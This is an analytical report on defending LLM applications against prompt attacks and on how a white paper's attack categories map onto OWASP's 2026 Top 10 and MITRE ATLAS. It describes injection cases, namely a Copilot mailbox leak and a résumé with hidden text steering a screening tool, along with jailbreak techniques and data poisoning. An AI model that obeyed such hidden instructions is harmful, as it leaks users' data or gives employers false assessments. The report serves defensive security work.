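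Another control is human approval, which Citadelo recommends for actions such as sending, deleting and paying. It can prevent a great deal of damage, but only if the request clearly shows what will happen. In the Copilot attack, data left only after the victim clicked a link, but the link looked ordinary, so the click was not an informed decision. Frequent requests can cause a similar problem if people start approving them without reading.

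A developer can also keep trusted instructions apart from untrusted data. For example, one model could read an incoming email without access to any tools or other messages, and the application could display its summary as plain text. A second model, which can search the mailbox, would take instructions only from the user and never receive the email or the summary. Hidden instructions could still make the summary wrong, but they could not start a search. However, the assistant could no longer do jobs that require both reading a new email and searching the mailbox, such as finding earlier messages on the same subject.

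When a model needs powerful tools, ordinary code can check each action before it happens. Respan (2026), a company that sells testing for agents, describes OWASP's advice to send privileged requests through a policy engine that applies fixed rules. An attacker's prompt cannot override these rules, although a badly written rule may still permit something harmful.

### Why an application needs both

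Filters and damage limits cover different failures. Permission checks can stop the theft of the transaction record, which a filter cannot recognize. In the résumé attack, the harm is a false assessment, which the screening tool may need no special permissions to produce. Restricting its tools would not help, but a filter might find the hidden text, or a recruiter might catch the error by reading the résumé. Filters also matter when the harm is in the content of an answer, as in many jailbreaks.

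The two approaches also work together against persistent attackers. If a filter caught 91% of hostile emails, as Platform 2 did with jailbreak prompts, an attacker who sent 50 different messages would still get four or five past it on average. Damage limits would restrict what those messages could achieve. The filter would leave people fewer suspicious actions to review, and the security team could learn of the attack from the blocked messages.

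How much effort each defense deserves depends on the application. A chatbot that answers questions from public documents holds little worth stealing and can take few actions, so filters and output checks can provide most of the protection. For an agent that can move money or read private files, a company should set the permissions first, because even a very good filter will sometimes miss an attack.

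## Comparison with OWASP's Top 10 and MITRE ATLAS

*Securing GenAI* does not mention OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications or MITRE ATLAS, two widely used classifications in the same field. Any mapping between the three, including the one in the table below, is therefore an interpretation.

The schemes cannot map exactly onto one another because they sort different things. OWASP ranks risks to an application, some of which need no attacker. ATLAS, a catalog from the nonprofit research organization MITRE, lists what attackers do at each stage of an attack and includes case studies. Palo Alto Networks sorts prompts by the harm they do and the method they use.

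### OWASP's 2026 list

OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026. The descriptions below condense Respan's account of the entries.

| 2026 identifier | Risk | Place in 2025 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM01 | Prompt Injection | 1 | Input that changes the model's behavior in unintended ways |
| LLM02 | Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | Confidential data reaching an unauthorized channel |
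| LLM03 | Excessive Agency | 6 | More functions, permissions or autonomy than the task needs |
| LLM04 | Supply Chain | 3 | Compromised models, data, adapters or platforms |
| LLM05 | Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Corrupted training, fine-tuning or retrieval data |
| LLM06 | Unbounded Consumption | 10 | Overload, runaway costs and copying of the model |
| LLM07 | Misinformation | 9 | Wrong but credible output that a person or program relies on |
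| LLM08 | Hidden Context Exposure | 7 | Leaks of system prompts, tool schemas and similar text |
| LLM09 | Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | Flaws in the similarity search behind retrieval |
| LLM10 | Improper Output Handling | 5 | Passing unchecked output to a browser, database or shell |

Only the first two risks kept their places, so eight of the ten identifiers have changed meaning. LLM06 was Excessive Agency in the 2025 edition and is now Unbounded Consumption. An identifier cited in a security report without the year is therefore ambiguous.

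Earlier editions of OWASP's Top 10 ranked the risks by a community vote alone. In 2026, OWASP gave the vote three quarters of the weight and incident data one quarter. ReversingLabs, a software security company, reports that the project collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. The project then built classifiers to process the records and identified 6,639 (86%) as detailed enough to sort. The project leaders kept most of the weight on the vote because one unusual year of incidents could otherwise override the judgment of hundreds of practitioners.

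### Why prompt injection stayed first

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but by incident count alone it would not have made the top ten. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

This is plausible, but a low count can't confirm it, because the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or seldom gained anything from it. The rest of the list gives some reason for doubt, since sensitive information disclosure ranks near the top in both the vote and the incident record even though companies have worked to prevent data leaks for decades. Steve Wilson, the list's founder, also told ReversingLabs that injection techniques are improving faster than models' ability to detect them. Defenses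 outside the model could still account for part of the gap, since an injection that reaches a model with no useful permissions is unlikely to become a public incident.

The way people record incidents probably matters at least as much. Incident reports often describe the consequence of an injection rather than the injection itself. If hidden instructions in an email make an assistant leak a mailbox, the report may mention only the leak, and a classifier would then file it under disclosure. Vulnerability databases also tend to list flaws in particular products, whereas susceptibility to injection is a general property of language models. Both effects would lower the count of injection incidents even if nobody defended against injection. OWASP could check how many incidents in its other categories began with an injection.

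The weights alone don't explain why prompt injection came first, either. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection, which was first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where lower is better. A risk that was second in the vote and seventh on incidents would have beaten it with 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 7 = 3.25, and sensitive information disclosure probably did at least that well. OWASP therefore presumably combined scores instead of ranks, with prompt injection far enough ahead in the vote to make up for its low incident count.

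Misinformation, by contrast, did poorly in the vote but was among the leading risks by incident count, Respan reports, and it finished seventh. A database of AI harms is likely to contain many wrong answers that caused trouble, so the choice of databases may have raised this count just as it lowered the one for injection. A raw count also gives a minor error the same weight as a major theft. These are good reasons to keep the incident data at a quarter of the weight for now, but they also make the data a weak check on the vote.

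### How ATLAS describes an attack

MITRE modeled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalog of conventional cyberattacks. In both, a tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at one stage, such as initial access or exfiltration (getting data out). A technique is a way of achieving it, and may have sub-techniques. An analyst can describe an incident as a sequence of techniques and look for the point where a defender could have interrupted the attack.

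ATLAS has grown quickly. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the September 2025 version contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. MITRE (2026) lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques in the version of 27 May 2026. Any count soon goes out of date because MITRE has moved to monthly releases, as Cunningham and Dotter explain in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (2026). They write that a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft and JPMorganChase, helped develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

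Much of this growth concerns agents. The September 2025 version added seven techniques and eight sub-techniques, most of them specific to agents, which MITRE developed with the security company Zenity. ATLAS now has a close match for each of the three agent weaknesses in the white paper. Memory corruption corresponds to "AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory", and tool schema exposure to "Discover AI Agent Configuration: Tool Definitions". For tool misuse, MITRE broadened an older technique, "LLM Plugin Compromise", and renamed it "AI Agent Tool Invocation". The white paper kept its scheme short by fitting these weaknesses into its four existing harms, but a defender needs to distinguish an attacker who writes to an agent's memory from one who reads its configuration.

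The same version introduced a maturity level for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have made it work in an academic setting, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. The white paper's table has nothing similar, so a company could not use its marks to decide which threats to address first.

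MITRE has since added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents to ATT&CK itself. Both appear in version 20, released on 13 October 2026, according to a Japanese news report, 三村 (2026), *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*. Security teams that already label incidents with ATT&CK can now record some attacks on AI applications without adopting a second catalog.

### Matching the categories

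The table lists the closest counterparts to the four harms. It also includes knowledge poisoning, which the white paper treats as a family of techniques but which has its own entries in the other two schemes.

| White paper | OWASP 2026 | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | LLM01 Prompt Injection; LLM03 Excessive Agency if the model can act | AML.T0051 LLM Prompt Injection; AML.T0053 AI Agent Tool Invocation |
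| Guardrail bypass | LLM01 Prompt Injection | AML.T0054 LLM Jailbreak |
| Information leakage | LLM02 Sensitive Information Disclosure; LLM08 Hidden Context Exposure | AML.T0057 LLM Data Leakage; AML.T0056 Extract LLM System Prompt |
| Infrastructure attack | LLM06 Unbounded Consumption; LLM10 Improper Output Handling | AML.T0029 Denial of AI Service; AML.T0034 Cost Harvesting |
| Knowledge poisoning | LLM05 Data and Model Poisoning; sometimes LLM09 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | AML.T0020 Poison Training Data; AML.T0070 RAG Poisoning |

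Of the white paper's categories, information leakage matches OWASP's and MITRE's most closely, though both of them separate system prompt leaks from leaks of other data, while the white paper combines them. OWASP also judges the seriousness of system prompt leaks differently, because it has long held that developers should never treat the prompt as a secret. In its view, a leak matters mainly when the prompt contains something that helps an attacker, such as a password or the rules for approving a payment. In the shopping assistant example, OWASP would probably see the main mistake as putting an unannounced discount in the prompt at all.

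OWASP's list does not distinguish between goal hijacking and guardrail bypass. Its 2025 entry on prompt injection, LLM01, covers both because it classifies jailbreaking as a form of injection. ATLAS separates them, listing injection and jailbreaks as different techniques.

Infrastructure attacks have no single equivalent because the category combines harms with different causes. OWASP classes running up a bill as unbounded consumption. Remote code execution can result from improper output handling, if an application runs whatever the model writes, or from excessive agency, if the model has an unnecessary tool for running commands. These harms also need different precautions, since a spending limit doesn't stop malicious code.

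### Entries without a counterpart

Two of OWASP's risks have no real equivalent in the white paper. One of them, Supply Chain, covers compromises before an application receives any prompt, for example in a downloaded adapter (a small add-on that changes a model's behavior) or on a platform that converts models between formats. The white paper covers backdoors, which overlap slightly with this risk, but it doesn't classify the ways a tampered model could reach a developer. ATLAS has a technique for supply chain compromise.

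The other risk is misinformation, which needs no attacker because a model can invent a false answer. A classification of attacks therefore has good reason to leave it out. But OWASP's category also fits the Solana incident, in which a developer relied on a fraudulent but credible address in ChatGPT's code. "Misinformation" describes this better than the white paper's "infrastructure attack". If the scammers planted the address for AI tools to find, "data poisoning" describes how it got into the code.

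The white paper describes prompt attacks in far more detail than OWASP or ATLAS. OWASP covers almost all of the 35 approaches in one entry, and ATLAS's jailbreak technique is broad enough to include roleplay, Crescendo and Bad Likert Judge. Testers need the finer distinctions because a model that detects one of these attacks may miss another. Other catalogs are longer, such as CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, which has more than 185 named techniques.

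More entries don't necessarily make a catalog more useful, however. In June 2026, the security company HiddenLayer shortened parts of its taxonomy (Lu, 2026, *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*). For example, it removed pictures made of keyboard characters as a separate technique and moved several other techniques under broader headings. Lu argues that a taxonomy with every possible prompt pattern becomes too noisy to help defenders.

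### The résumé in all three schemes

Each scheme has a different classification for the job applicant who hides a request for a favorable assessment in a résumé. Palo Alto Networks classifies this as goal hijacking by indirect prompt injection.

OWASP's list classifies the résumé attack as LLM01, and the 2025 entry includes a very similar scenario, in which an applicant splits the instructions across the résumé and the model combines them. If the screening tool could also invite or reject applicants without anyone checking, LLM03 would apply as well. This second label describes a weakness in the employer's design that exists even when every résumé is honest.

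An ATLAS analyst would record the attack itself as AML.T0051.001, the indirect form of prompt injection. Hiding the text from a human reader, perhaps in white letters on a white page, is AML.T0068, LLM Prompt Obfuscation. The bad hire that might follow is AML.T0048, External Harms, under the Impact tactic. ATLAS therefore includes the concealment, which neither "goal hijacking" nor LLM01 mentions. A defender could detect it by comparing the text a person sees with the text the model receives.

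### Is guardrail bypass an impact?

The white paper counts guardrail bypass as a harm, although it is usually a step toward another harm. HiddenLayer found the same problem in its own earlier list of attacker objectives. Lu writes that this list mixed intentions, impacts, kinds of failure and methods, with entries for both "alignment bypass or jailbreak" and the evasion of filters. He argues that attackers usually evade filters on the way to another goal, and that alignment bypass may be what makes data theft or an unauthorized tool call possible.

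HiddenLayer therefore rebuilt its objectives around the three traditional aims of information security. Confidentiality covers leaks of data, secrets and system prompts. Integrity covers changes to what the system does, including task redirection, steered recommendations and unauthorized use of tools. Availability covers outages, slower responses and inflated costs. The résumé trick would count as a steered recommendation. The white paper's infrastructure category would split, with excessive costs under availability and malicious commands mostly under integrity.

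But forbidden content can itself be the harm. If a chatbot gives someone instructions for a weapon, the attacker needs no further access to the system and may never send another message. HiddenLayer accepts this in practice. Its new scheme keeps "Content Policy Violation" as an integrity objective and divides it into subtypes such as phishing, self-harm and extremist content. No other objective in the scheme has subtypes.

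Guardrail bypass isn't an ideal fit for integrity, though. The three traditional security aims protect a system and the people who depend on it, but the victims of a phishing message may never have used the chatbot that wrote it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this more directly in its 2025 report AI 100-2, which lists four attacker objectives for generative AI: availability breakdown, integrity violation, privacy compromise and misuse enablement. Misuse enablement means getting around the owner's restrictions on a system's use, such as those meant to prevent harmful output. This is close to the white paper's guardrail bypass, so Palo Alto Networks was not alone in treating it as a goal.

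NIST's wording still puts the pancake recipe in the same category as the weapon instructions, since the shop's filter is also a restriction on use. It would be better to keep "forbidden content" as a harm and treat bypassing a filter as a method. An analyst would then record the weapon instructions as a harm. If a bypass led to stolen data, the analyst would list the attack under information leakage and record the bypass as a step. The pancake recipe would count only as a minor breach of the shop's policy. The change would also make the white paper's table more informative, because most approaches in it currently have the guardrail bypass label.

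NIST is revising its own scheme. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a new draft with the same title as AI 100-2. NIST (2026) says the draft focuses on agents and has a separate index of attacks on them. NIST is accepting comments until 18 December 2026.

### Choosing a scheme

OWASP's list is the best starting point for deciding what to fix first in an application. It includes risks that don't begin with a prompt, and each entry offers mitigation advice. Buyers and auditors also use it as a baseline, although Respan notes that it has no legal force. Palo Alto Networks itself based its November 2025 guide to LLM risks on the 2025 edition of the list.

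Companies that use agents also need OWASP's separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. OWASP published it on 9 December 2025, and its categories include goal hijacking, tool misuse and memory poisoning, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* explains. OWASP now applies the LLM list to models that are components of an application and the agentic list to models that act on their own. The white paper's goal hijacking therefore has a closer counterpart in the agentic list than in the LLM list, which most readers would check first.

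ATLAS is better for investigating an incident or planning a realistic attack exercise, because it preserves the order of events. In the Copilot case, an ATLAS record would list the hostile email, the mailbox search and the link as separate steps.

The white paper is most useful for designing test prompts. A team can choose the approaches from its list that suit the application and write several prompts for each. The four harms can help the team decide what counts as a successful test, such as a leaked customer record or a model that stops doing its task.
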